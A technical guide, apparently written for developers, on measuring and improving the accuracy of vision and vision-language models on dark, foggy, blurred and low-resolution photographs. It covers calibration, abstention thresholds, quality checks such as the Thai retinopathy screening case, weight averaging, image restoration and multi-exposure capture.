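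Developers can extend the test with unlabelled uploads. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes a method that compares how often pairs of models agree on clean pictures and on shifted ones. If accuracy on the shifted pictures is linearly related to accuracy on the clean ones, agreement follows the same line. Developers can therefore fit the line without labels and use it to estimate accuracy on the shifted pictures. This relationship may not hold for dim or noisy photographs, so developers still need a labelled sample of those.

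### Sampling error

For n independent photographs and a measured accuracy p, the 95 percent margin of error is approximately:

Margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A model that gets 75 percent of 400 photographs right has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 400), or about 4 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many photographs. About 5.6 percent of VizWiz photographs were too dark, so a random sample of 400 similar photographs would include only about 22 dark ones, with a margin of 18 points at the same accuracy. The developer should collect extra dark photographs, report accuracy on them separately, and weight them by their true share in any overall figure.

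Several photographs of one object count for less than the same number of photographs of different objects. If there are m photographs of each object, and r is the correlation between the results for two photographs of the same object, then:

Effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

With ten photographs of each of 40 objects and a correlation of 0.5 between photographs of the same object, the 400 photographs give about as much information as 73 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 4 to 10 points. Jahan and colleagues allowed for this correlation by resampling whole objects. Their best model's macro-F1 was 98.8 percent, with an interval from 94.5 to 99.4. Treating all 4,160 pictures as independent would have suggested a margin of a few tenths of a point.

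### Weighting by how often faults occur

An overall accuracy figure should weight the results on good and faulty photographs by their shares of real uploads.

In the CHI 2026 study of product photographs by blind people, GPT-4.1 identified about 98 percent of the products in good photographs and 75 percent in faulty ones. If 40 percent of an app's uploads are faulty, the model's overall accuracy would be 0.60 × 98 + 0.40 × 75, or 88.8 percent. Automated checks found faults in 58 percent of the Tencent sample, and at that share the accuracy would be 84.7 percent. The two studies define faults differently, so a developer should use one definition to measure the share of faulty uploads and the model's accuracy on good and faulty photographs.

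The share of faulty photographs can also change which model is best. Suppose a second model gets 99 percent of good photographs right but only 70 percent of faulty ones. If 10 percent of uploads are faulty, the second model gets slightly more right overall, 96.1 percent against the first model's 95.7. If 40 percent are faulty, it gets fewer right, 87.4 percent against 88.8.

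## Confidence scores, quality checks and refusal

A system does not have to answer every photograph it receives. It can answer, answer with a warning, ask for another photograph, or refuse. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong and on how much a wrong answer costs compared with a rejection. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, c_w the cost to the user of a wrong answer, and c_r the cost of a rejection. Answering has an expected cost of (1 − p) · c_w, so the system should answer when:

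p > 1 − c_r / c_w

If confusing two medicines is a hundred times as bad as taking a second photograph, the system should answer only when it is more than 99 percent likely to be right. If misnaming a garden plant is only twice as bad as retaking the photograph, 50 percent is enough. Rejecting a photograph is a greater burden on blind users, who often need several attempts already. It is also worse in a room that stays dark, where the second photograph will probably be no better than the first.

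A warning lets the user decide whether to trust an answer, but it has to appear on the answers that are likely to be wrong. Garg and colleagues, who tested captions of product photographs taken by blind people, point out that VLMs may word uncertain answers confidently and hedge correct ones.

### Calibration

To apply the rule, a system needs an estimate of p. The usual one is the model's confidence, which for a classifier is the highest of its output probabilities. A model is well calibrated if about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. To measure expected calibration error (ECE), a tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin b by its share of the N answers:

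ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 dim photographs:

| Confidence | Photographs | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| 90–100% | 500 | 96% | 80% | 16 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 16, or 16 points. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a rejection, the system should answer only when p is above 90 percent. Going by its confidence, it would answer the 500 photographs in the last row and get 100 of them wrong. With accurate probabilities, it would reject these photographs too, because even in this group p is only 80 percent.

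A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help decide which photographs to reject. A model that is right 68 percent of the time and reports 68 percent confidence for every photograph has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Testers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

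Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, showed that calibration tends to worsen as images move away from the training data. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet pictures degraded by 16 types of corruption, each at five strengths. They also compared several remedies, including temperature scaling and ensembles. Temperature scaling divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, which usually lowers overconfidence without changing the chosen label. The developer sets the constant using ordinary labelled pictures. The ensemble averaged the probabilities from ten separately trained networks.

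| Method | ECE, lower quartile of the 80 versions | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Ensemble | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling helped less than the ensemble because one constant cannot suit both clean and badly degraded pictures. The ensemble needs ten times the computation, though Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit.

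### Vision-language models in fog

A VLM can give its confidence in two ways. Software can read the probability that the model assigns to its chosen answer, or the prompt can ask the model to write a number. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, measured both in October by adding simulated fog to 1,000 COCO pictures. At a depth of z metres, the share of an object's light that gets through is:

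t = e^(−3.912 · z / V)

V is the visibility, the distance at which a black object keeps only 2 percent of its contrast. Grey haze replaces the lost light. Five small open models, with 2 to 5 billion parameters, chose the name of the object in a red box from four options. Qwen3-VL-2B was right on 99 percent of the clear pictures, 97 percent at a visibility of 62.5 metres, 74 percent at 15.6 metres and 25 percent at 3.9 metres, which is chance level. The table gives the results at 7.8 metres. Its last two columns show the results when the models could also choose not to answer, with that option worded in two ways.

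| Model | Accuracy | Confidence from probabilities | Written confidence | Chose "too unclear to decide" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 38% | 82% | 90% | 85% | 53% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 31% | 68% | 92% | 97% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 36% | 82% | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 41% | 85% | 72% | 95% | 88% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 28% | 39% | – | 100% | 99% |

In the thickest fog, with a visibility of 1.95 metres, the first four models were guessing, but the confidence calculated from their probabilities was still 68 to 84 percent. Asking the models to state a low confidence if the image was too unclear did not help. Even with this instruction, Qwen3-VL-2B stated an average confidence of 96 percent on pictures where it was right 22 percent of the time.

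In moderate fog, Qwen3-VL-2B's confidence was still usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.98 at 62.5 metres and 0.89 at 15.6 metres, so a developer with labelled foggy pictures could set a useful threshold for those conditions. At 1.95 metres the AUROC was 0.53, barely above chance, and no threshold would have separated right answers from wrong ones.

ImageNet-C, a standard corruption benchmark, would have missed the problem. Fauzan and Surya estimate that its five fog levels correspond to typical visibilities of 110 to 55 metres. In that range, every model's accuracy stayed within five points of its accuracy on clean images.

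Fog only partly reproduces the conditions of a dark kitchen, since it lowers contrast without adding noise. The models were also much smaller than those behind the leading assistants and had to answer immediately, without reasoning. However, Fauzan and Surya cite an earlier study of small vision-language models with photographic faults. There too, written confidence stayed nearly constant, while the probabilities still helped to detect errors.

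### Saying that a picture is unreadable

The same models usually chose "too unclear to decide" at 7.8 metres when they had the option, even though their confidence in a forced answer was high. An app that offers this option can therefore catch errors that a confidence threshold would miss. The wording matters, at least for Qwen3-VL-2B, which declined far less often when the option was "I don't know". SmolVLM2, however, chose "too unclear" for 96 percent of the clear pictures, so developers need to measure refusals on good photographs too.

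The models did much worse on yes-or-no questions. When asked whether the object in the box was, say, a bus, the four models other than SmolVLM2 chose the "too unclear" option at most 10 percent of the time at 7.8 metres. Without that option, Qwen3-VL-2B, InternVL3.5-2B and Gemma-4-E2B answered "no" almost every time at 1.95 metres, even when the correct answer was "yes". LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 made the same kind of error in the dark. Someone who asks whether there is a step ahead may get the answer "no" only because the picture is too unclear to tell.

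Refusal was also poor in *VisionTrap* (2025), where LLaVA failed to decline 99 percent of the unanswerable questions that came with answer options. These were unanswerable because of the question itself or the subject, not the quality of the picture.

Open answers are harder to score because a model can mention the blur and still invent a brand name. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), which blurs parts of scientific figures, therefore scores acknowledging the problem and giving a specific answer separately. It also distinguishes between text that nobody could recover and text that a reader could infer from the rest of the figure, where refusing to answer would be too cautious. *Knowing What Not to Answer* (2026) requires a response to state that the detail is not visible and briefly explain why. It accepts a guess only alongside such a statement.

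### Estimating accuracy without labels

Confidence can also help a developer estimate accuracy on a whole batch of uploads that nobody has labelled. Simply averaging the confidence fails if the model is overconfident. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which has three steps:

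1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled pictures like those it was trained on.
2. Find the confidence threshold below which the same share of those pictures falls.
3. Count the share of unlabelled pictures below the threshold. This share is the estimated error rate.

Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 labelled pictures wrong, and its 100 least confident answers are those with a confidence below 0.62. If 1,250 of 5,000 new uploads fall below 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 75 percent. This estimate is accurate if the share of new answers below 0.62 matches the share that are wrong, even if answers with a confidence of 0.62 are not right 62 percent of the time.

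The researchers compared ATC with average confidence and other methods, after temperature scaling. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 group ImageNet's categories into broad classes. Their "new subtypes" are kinds of animal or object that belong to a known class but were absent from training. The table shows by how many points the estimates missed the true accuracy, on average, for one type of network:

| Test pictures | Average confidence | ATC |
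|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected pictures and drawings | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| Living-17, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 14.5 |
| Nonliving-26, familiar subtypes | 16.1 | 10.2 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 29.9 | 20.1 |

ATC was better in every row, but an estimate that is off by 15 or 20 points is too inaccurate to rely on. A developer whose users photograph unfamiliar kinds of stove could get a reassuring estimate even though the model's error rate is high.

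Garg and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can determine a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled pictures unless those pictures and the training distribution together determine the correct labels. Under covariate shift, where the mix of pictures changes but the correct label for any given picture does not, this condition holds only within the range of the training pictures. It therefore fails for nearly black photographs if the training data contain none.

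The fog results show how large ATC's error could be. In the thickest fog, Qwen3-VL-2B's confidence averaged 81 percent. If the threshold from clear pictures were 0.5, at most 38 percent of the foggy answers could fall below it, because a larger share would pull the average under 81 percent. ATC would then estimate accuracy at 62 percent or more, when it was really 25 percent. ATC is therefore better for warning of a change than for measuring accuracy. If the monthly estimate drops, the developer should label a sample of recent uploads, but a steady estimate does not prove that nothing has changed.

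### Quality checks

A quality check rejects a photograph, or prompts the user for another, before the model answers. It usually measures properties such as sharpness, brightness or the size of the subject. It can run on the phone and, unlike a low confidence score, can show the user what to change.

Any check trades wrong answers for rejected users. The 1,000 dim photographs in the calibration example show the trade if the system rejects those with low confidence:

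| Reject below | Wrong answers given | Photographs rejected | Rejected although the answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 320 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% confidence | 220 | 200 | 100 |
| 90% confidence | 100 | 500 | 280 |

Raising the threshold from 70 to 90 percent prevents 120 more wrong answers and blocks 180 more right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a blocked right one, as in the rule above.

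Checks based on how good a picture looks strike the wrong balance between preventing wrong answers and blocking right ones when the model's weaknesses differ from a person's. For example, some models can still name objects in pictures that look black to people. The right strictness also depends on the model. At the accuracies in Garg and colleagues' test of product captions, rejecting 400 faulty photographs of packaged products would prevent 100 wrong answers from GPT-4.1 and block 300 right ones. With Molmo, it would prevent 256 wrong answers and block 144 right ones. Rejecting photographs whose only fault is rotation makes little sense for GPT-4.1 but more sense for Molmo, which usually fails on them.

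A quality check should be tuned to the errors of the model behind it. The developer can run the model on a labelled sample of uploads, fit a simple classifier that predicts from measurements of the picture when the model will be wrong, and set the threshold by weighing the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of rejecting a usable photograph. The sample must include photographs that the existing check rejects, or the developer cannot tell how many of them the model would have got right. The developer needs to repeat the process whenever the model changes.

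### Quality scores for face photographs

Face recognition models have improved, but the check on their input photographs has stayed the same. A face matcher converts two photographs into vectors and declares a match if they are similar enough. Border agencies and other users often give each photograph a quality score first and reject those with low scores, assuming they would fail to match. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* that poor scores do not always predict failed matches. The report draws on tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the UN refugee agency (UNHCR).

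Quality scores would become less useful for rejecting photographs if matching improved. Suppose, using invented figures, that a check rejects the lowest-scoring 100 of 1,000 photographs. If an older matcher would have failed on 20 of them, the check prevents 20 failures and makes 80 people repeat their photograph unnecessarily. If a newer matcher would fail on only 2, the check prevents 2 failures and makes 98 people do so. An unnecessary rejection may be a hardship for a refugee who has travelled to a registration centre.

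The finding is only "not always", so quality scores can still be useful. A passport photograph has to match for years, possibly on several systems, so an agency may reasonably require a better picture than its current matcher needs.

### Eye screening in Thailand

The best-known case of a quality check causing trouble is Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In Thailand, nurses photograph patients' retinas and usually send the pictures to a specialist, who replies within one or two weeks. The system was supposed to give an answer immediately. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) is a study of its use in 11 clinics. The visits took place over eight months in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, and lighting varied from clinic to clinic (Beede, 2020,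 *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

Google's developers had trained the system on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a fixed quality standard. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of 1,838 images. The share of patients affected could be higher because each has two eyes. If a fifth of images failed independently, 36 percent of patients would have at least one image rejected.

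Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Beede and colleagues' fieldwork also found that nurses spent time retaking or editing rejected pictures and were frustrated at having to refer patients whose eyes looked healthy to them. The team then changed the study's rules so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patients' records before patients had to travel.

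*A “Do No Harm” Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach* cites the system as having reduced the quality of care. The delays and journeys support this claim for some patients, but the fieldwork did not establish whether more people lost their sight or went undiagnosed.

It is also unclear whether the standard was too strict. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* covers 29,943 images from Thailand's national programme. A human grader, the algorithm or both rejected 4,595 of them. Expert adjudicators reviewed a sample of the images on which the two disagreed about quality, and agreed with the algorithm 70.9 percent of the time. The nurses complained about different images, but this result is a reason not to assume that the nurses were right.

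Rejected images can still contain useful information. In *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, 4,057 of 19,408 images were ungradable. An algorithm classified even these more accurately than human graders did, though that does not make it accurate enough to send a patient home. According to *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, about half of patients with ungradable images have significant eye disease. A cloudy lens, for instance, spoils the photograph and also needs treatment. For these patients, a rejected image is a warning sign. A quality check tuned only to the model's errors on retinopathy could miss other diseases.

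Better photographs may help more than a different threshold. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, 31.0 percent of patients photographed with a hand-held camera had at least one eye that a grader could not assess. After drops to widen the pupils, the share was 11.4 percent. The system in *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, tested in Dominica, can prompt for a new picture while the patient is still in the chair.

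The Dominica researchers did not use that feature, and they excluded patients if the human grader had rejected the images of both eyes. The system had still graded those images, so comparing its grades with a later eye examination would have shown how many rejections were necessary. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later study in Thailand, reports 94.7 percent accuracy for sight-threatening disease and referrals for 31.5 percent of 7,651 patients. That share combines referrals for retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so it cannot show how many people had to travel because of a bad photograph.

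## Ways to reduce the loss of accuracy

Rejecting a bad photograph prevents a wrong answer but leaves the user without an answer. Developers can get more correct answers by changing the model's training, repairing the photograph before the model processes it, or changing how the camera takes it.

### Broader training data

CLIP is the best-known example of a model whose robustness comes from its training data. Its accuracy fell by about 6 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while that of most earlier classifiers fell by about 12. CLIP was trained on 400 million web pictures and their captions, so the smaller drop could have come from the number of pictures, their variety or the text.

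*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* tested whether CLIP's robustness comes from training on text or from the variety of its training pictures. The researchers found the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained one network on the text and another of the same design on the usual labels. Both were about as robust as ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The researchers also trained a network without a language model on a more varied Flickr collection, taking its labels from category names in the captions. It performed about as well as a network trained CLIP's way on the same pictures. They concluded that variety explained nearly all of CLIP's advantage. However, their test sets contained drawings, odd viewpoints and similar changes, so the result doesn't show how much variety helps with darkness or blur.

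Collecting more web pictures may not help much further. Wang and colleagues built vision-language models on encoders trained with up to 100 billion image-text pairs and found no consistent gain from the larger collections. A developer who wants a model to cope with unusual photographs should also check what a quality filter removes, since both filters they tested worsened results on tasks involving cultural diversity.

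Training on photographs taken by actual users is an obvious step, but there appears to be no published measurement of how much it helps. Garg and colleagues, who tested captions of blind people's product photographs, recommend fine-tuning open models but did not try it. The closest evidence comes from Cidon and colleagues, whose classifier gave more consistent predictions after fine-tuning on photographs from two phones.

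### Training on degraded copies

Augmentation adds altered copies of the training pictures and keeps their labels. For poor light, the most realistic copies have noise added to the raw signal, as in DarkQA. Park and colleagues wrote their program for testing, but a developer could adapt it for training:

1. **Undo the camera's processing.** Recover the raw mosaic, as DarkQA does, and split it into four planes (one red, two green, one blue), each half the picture's height and width.
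2. **Reduce the light.** Pick a random number of stops, s, and divide the signal by 2^s.
3. **Add shot noise.** Replace each pixel's expected photon count with a random draw from a Poisson distribution with that mean.
4. **Add the sensor's own errors.** Pick a random gain, between 0.1 and 6 in DarkQA, and add read noise and row noise that grow with it. Then add a rounding error of up to half a unit either way.
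5. **Rebuild the picture.** Turn the raw signal back into an ordinary colour picture.
6. **Train on the result** with the original label, alongside the undamaged picture.

DarkQA draws its noise from the same range at every level of darkness. Tying the noise to the number of stops lost, as in the second step, is more realistic. A pixel that would record 10,000 photons in good light records about 156 after losing six stops. Brightening it by a factor of 64 restores its average value to 10,000, but with a standard deviation of 800, compared with 100 in good light. The developer should leave out copies so dark that nobody could identify the subject, because they teach the model to guess the most common label.

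It is uncertain how much augmentation, or training on altered pictures, improves accuracy. Baek and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of a picture, and DeepAugment, which distorts pictures with a neural network. With automatic exposure, it scored 53.2 percent on photographs of a screen and 36.2 percent on photographs of prints, compared with 32.1 and 17.6 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. But the more accurate network was also trained on a larger version of ImageNet, so augmentation may account for only part of the difference.

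*CLEAR* provides a more controlled comparison using Bagel, a model that can both answer questions about pictures and generate them. Fine-tuning on corrupted pictures raised Bagel's average score on six sets of strongly degraded images from 59.6 to 62.1, while extra training in text-only reasoning left it at 59.6. *Robust-R1* (2025) trains a vision-language model on 11,000 degraded pictures to identify the damage and reason about its effects before answering. On R-Bench, a test of real-world degradations, the model outperformed the others its developers compared it with.

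Training a model to handle one image fault may not help it with another. A network trained on noisy pictures can learn to average neighbouring pixels, which cancels out random errors. A blurred picture has already lost its fine detail, so more averaging can only make it worse. Such training may not even help with a different strength of the same fault. Pathak and colleagues trained extra parameters for low-resolution pictures, at first using only sizes from 16 to 32 pixels. The weighted robustness score rose from 30.7 to 34.0 at 16 pixels but stayed at 64.8 at 32 pixels. When they added sizes up to 128 pixels, the scores reached 35.5 and 66.4.

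Training on artificial faults may not prepare a model for real ones. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial corruptions often did not carry over to natural variation in photographs. Developers should therefore train on faults common in users' uploads, at a wide range of strengths, and test on real photographs.

### Fine-tuning and weight averaging

Fine-tuning a broadly trained model on a narrower set of pictures can make it less robust. Training reinforces any pattern that separates the categories in the new pictures, even if that pattern doesn't work on other pictures. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) notes that earlier research found full fine-tuning can distort the features a model has already learned.

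*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) measured this with a large CLIP model and proposed a simple remedy, WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models. The table gives accuracy in percent. The five shifted sets include ObjectNet, a set of phone photographs of household objects.

| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Average of five shifted sets |
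|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6 | 69.1 | 73.4 |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2 | 67.2 | 72.6 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2 | 63.3 | 68.6 |
| Average of original and fully tuned | 86.8 | 71.1 | 76.9 |

Full fine-tuning raised accuracy by almost 10 points on ImageNet but lowered it by almost 5 on the shifted sets. A developer looking only at ImageNet accuracy could easily miss this loss. In one comparison, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points.

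If θ₀ is the list of the original model's weights and θ₁ the list after fine-tuning, the combined model has the weights:

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

With α at 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning changed from 0.20 to 0.30 becomes 0.25. Averaging works here because the tuned network started from the original, and the networks on the straight line between them also have low error. Averaging two networks trained separately from scratch usually gives one that is no better than chance. The two models also make different mistakes. In the version that tunes only the last layer, the original was more confident on most of the shifted pictures and the tuned one was more confident on ImageNet, so the combined model's predictions tended to match those of the more reliable model. The combined model takes no more computation to run than either of the others.

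*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) later compared the same methods on a smaller CLIP model and found that averaging protected accuracy less completely. Averaging raised accuracy on ImageNetV2 from the original model's 61.9 percent to 73.1, and on sketches from 48.3 to 51.6. But it lowered accuracy on artistic renditions from 77.6 to 75.1, and on ImageNet-A, a set of natural pictures chosen because a classifier got them wrong, from 50.1 to 47.6. The averaged model still beat the fine-tuned one on all four sets. Most of its advantage over the original came from ImageNetV2, the set most like the pictures used for fine-tuning.

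Averaging can also fail if fine-tuning moves the weights too far. In *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023), which trains on partly masked pictures, an equal mix was no longer close to the best, and the researchers suspect this is why. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) describes another variant, which averages several models fine-tuned with different settings.

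None of these comparisons isolates darkness, noise or blur. A developer who fine-tunes on users' photographs can test several values of α on good and faulty pictures without retraining the model.

### Restoration before recognition

Restoration programs brighten, denoise, sharpen or enlarge a picture before the model receives it. They leave the model unchanged, so an app can use them with any model.

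Whether low-light enhancement improves accuracy depends on how dark the picture is. Park and colleagues tested four enhancement programs on the noisy version of DarkQA. In the main comparison, enhancement clearly raised accuracy at 7.5 and 9 stops of darkness but lowered it at 2, 4 and 6 stops, and accuracy never returned to its well-lit level. The researchers suggest that the programs may suit only certain degrees of darkness.

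An app should therefore not enhance every dim picture. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 percent of uploads are very dark and 20 percent are moderately dark, and that enhancement raises accuracy by 10 points on the very dark ones but lowers it by 3 on the moderately dark ones. Enhancing both groups lowers overall accuracy by 0.1 points (0.05 × 10 − 0.20 × 3 = −0.1), while enhancing only the very dark ones raises it by 0.5 points.

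The type of fault matters too. In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) added noise, blur, snow and fog to pictures and tried to remove them with restoration programs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. On the original pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 77.9% and LLaVA-1.6 scored 63.8%.

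| Fault | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | After restoration | LLaVA-1.6 | After restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 65.5 | 69.3 | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| Motion blur | 61.4 | 70.3 | 55.1 | 59.4 |
| Defocus blur | 54.2 | 53.9 | 51.5 | 51.6 |
| Snow | 64.6 | 65.4 | 55.4 | 56.4 |
| Fog | 73.7 | 73.6 | 62.7 | 61.2 |

Restoration with NAFNet recovered about half of the accuracy lost to motion blur but almost none of the accuracy lost to defocus. Qwen's scores on mathematical questions fell sharply after restoration, but these results are doubtful because Qwen also scored exactly zero on the picture questions in another set, ScienceQA, after every kind of restoration, which suggests a software fault in the experiment.

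Xing and colleagues also offer weak evidence for a "visual-quality paradox", in which models sometimes do better on degraded pictures than on clean ones. LLaVA-1.5 scored an average of 1.08 points higher on mathematical questions with degraded pictures, but it had answered only 23.3 percent of them correctly with clean ones. The much stronger Qwen model never scored higher with degraded pictures in their main results.

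Restoring a picture can make it look better but harder to classify, because restoration programs are trained to produce clean pictures rather than correct labels. Suppose a noisy patch on a grey background of 50 is equally likely to contain a stripe with a pixel value of 40 or 60. A program trained to minimise squared error will output 50, because the expected squared error is 100, compared with 200 for either 40 or 60. This erases the stripe. A program that generates plausible detail would draw one of the two stripes and be wrong half the time. In both cases, the restored picture no longer shows the uncertainty. It may also contain textures that were not in the classifier's training data.

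Super-resolution can greatly reduce accuracy on very low-resolution pictures. Pathak and colleagues used five super-resolution programs to enlarge pictures for a CLIP-type model. With the same preprocessing but no super-resolution, the model's accuracy averaged 25.0 percent on 16-pixel pictures and 51.2 percent on 32-pixel ones. Every program lowered these scores, to between 8.8 and 20.9 percent at 16 pixels and between 26.9 and 48.0 percent at 32 pixels.

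A model can instead learn to restore only what it needs for the answer. *CLEAR* trains Bagel either to answer directly or to generate a cleaner version of the picture first. The model then reasons from the numbers that encode this version, without turning them into pixels. The training rewards correct answers but not the appearance of the cleaner version. On strongly degraded pictures, this method raised Bagel's average score from 59.6 to 65.0. Restoring the pictures beforehand raised it to only 61.4 with NAFNet and 61.9 with a large image generator, Qwen-Image-2.0.

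The score on clean pictures also rose, from 66.9 to 70.3, so part of the improvement is not specific to degraded ones. The accuracy drop between clean and degraded pictures shrank by only 2 points, from 7.3 to 5.3. The training also used the same 16 types of corruption as the test, though the model gained a similar 5.4 points on R-Bench, a test built by other researchers. Generating the cleaner version takes 30 steps in the published set-up, so these answers need more computation.

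### Extra parameters for small pictures

Pathak and colleagues designed LR-TK0 to make a model more accurate on low-resolution images without changing its existing weights. It adds a learned correction to each patch's vector before each block of the network. A standard CLIP-type encoder has 196 patches, 12 blocks and vectors of 768 numbers, so with one more set of corrections at the start, LR-TK0 adds 196 × 13 × 768, or about 2 million, parameters to a model of 150 million.

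The training needs no labels. An image generator made 30 pictures for each of 7,000 captions, and the researchers shrank each picture to random sizes between 16 and 128 pixels. The unchanged model computed a vector for the full-size picture. Training then adjusted the corrections until the small and full-size copies both gave vectors close to it. The table gives average accuracy on the 15 datasets of the low-resolution benchmark, in percent:

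| Picture size | EVA-02-CLIP | With LR-TK0 | MetaCLIP | With LR-TK0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 28.1 | 31.3 | 23.4 | 30.2 |
| 32 pixels | 53.5 | 54.1 | 47.0 | 51.0 |
| 64 pixels | 65.2 | 64.8 | 62.9 | 62.6 |
| 224 pixels | 69.6 | 69.0 | 69.4 | 67.9 |

The corrections help at 16 and 32 pixels but slightly hurt performance above that. Because the original weights are unchanged, a developer can switch the corrections off for larger pictures. With the weights frozen, the corrections raised EVA-02-CLIP's average relative robustness at 16 pixels from 38.0 to 42.3 percent. Fine-tuning the last four blocks instead lowered it to 31.1 percent.

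Even with LR-TK0, the models get more than two thirds of the 16-pixel pictures wrong. If a larger original exists, cropping the subject from it is a better solution.

### Letting the model choose the exposure

Software cannot recover detail that the sensor never recorded, but another exposure may capture it. Lens, a method by Baek and colleagues, photographs the scene at several combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture. It runs the classifier on every shot and keeps the one with the highest confidence:

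Chosen setting = the p that maximises max_c P(c | x_p)

Here x_p is the photograph taken with setting p, and c ranges over the possible labels. Averaged over 12 models, Lens scored 85.6 percent on ImageNet-ES, the photographs of a screen, compared with 59.8 percent for automatic exposure. On the photographs of prints, Lens scored 59.8 percent, compared with 34.2 percent for automatic exposure.

These scores use all 27 manual settings. To save time, the camera can try fewer settings or only those with short shutter times, as this comparison with ResNet-18 shows:

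| Shots | Capture time | Accuracy, screen | Accuracy, prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | – | 39.2% | 13.1% |
| All 27 settings | 2.41 s | 73.8% | 34.6% |
| 6 settings | 0.53 s | 73.4% | 26.9% |
| 18 fastest settings | 0.16 s | 73.7% | 25.1% |

On the screen, the shortcuts cost almost nothing. On the prints, they gave up more than a third of the gain.

Lens fails when the classifier is confident and wrong. If it had always found a setting that gave the right answer where one existed, the 12 models would have averaged 95.4 percent on the screen and 77.3 percent on the prints. Im, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Plasticity*, therefore choose shots in a different way. Their method, MVP, makes 64 cropped or mirrored versions of each shot. It then compares the model's early features for the most confident versions with its features for ordinary ImageNet pictures. For each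 layer l, μ and σ² are the features' mean and variance, and the starred values are those for ImageNet:

S = −(1/L) · Σ (‖μ_l − μ*_l‖² + ‖σ²_l − σ²*_l‖²)

The five shots with the highest S go forward, with 320 versions between them. MVP keeps the 3 percent of versions with the least uncertain predictions and takes a majority vote. The table compares it with simpler choices, all using a fine-tuned version of CLIP:

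| Method | Screen | Prints |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 52.6% | 39.5% |
| Lens | 84.4% | 64.7% |
| Vote over 5 random shots | 86.5% | 61.9% |
| Vote over all 27 shots | 87.3% | 66.4% |
| MVP | 87.9% | 67.3% |

Most of MVP's lead over Lens comes from voting, since a vote over all 27 shots does almost as well as MVP. With six shots, MVP still scored 86.7 and 63.8 percent. New exposures worked better than copies of the automatic photograph with the colours and brightness changed in software. When Im and colleagues added such copies to seven other adaptation methods, all seven became less accurate on the screen.

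These gains may be much smaller outside the two datasets, since the advantage over automatic exposure disappeared in Yuan and colleagues' small test with larger, sharper prints. Im and colleagues recommend MVP for static scenes that need precision, such as in industrial inspection. With a handheld phone, the subject or the phone may move between shots.

### Options for the app, the model or both

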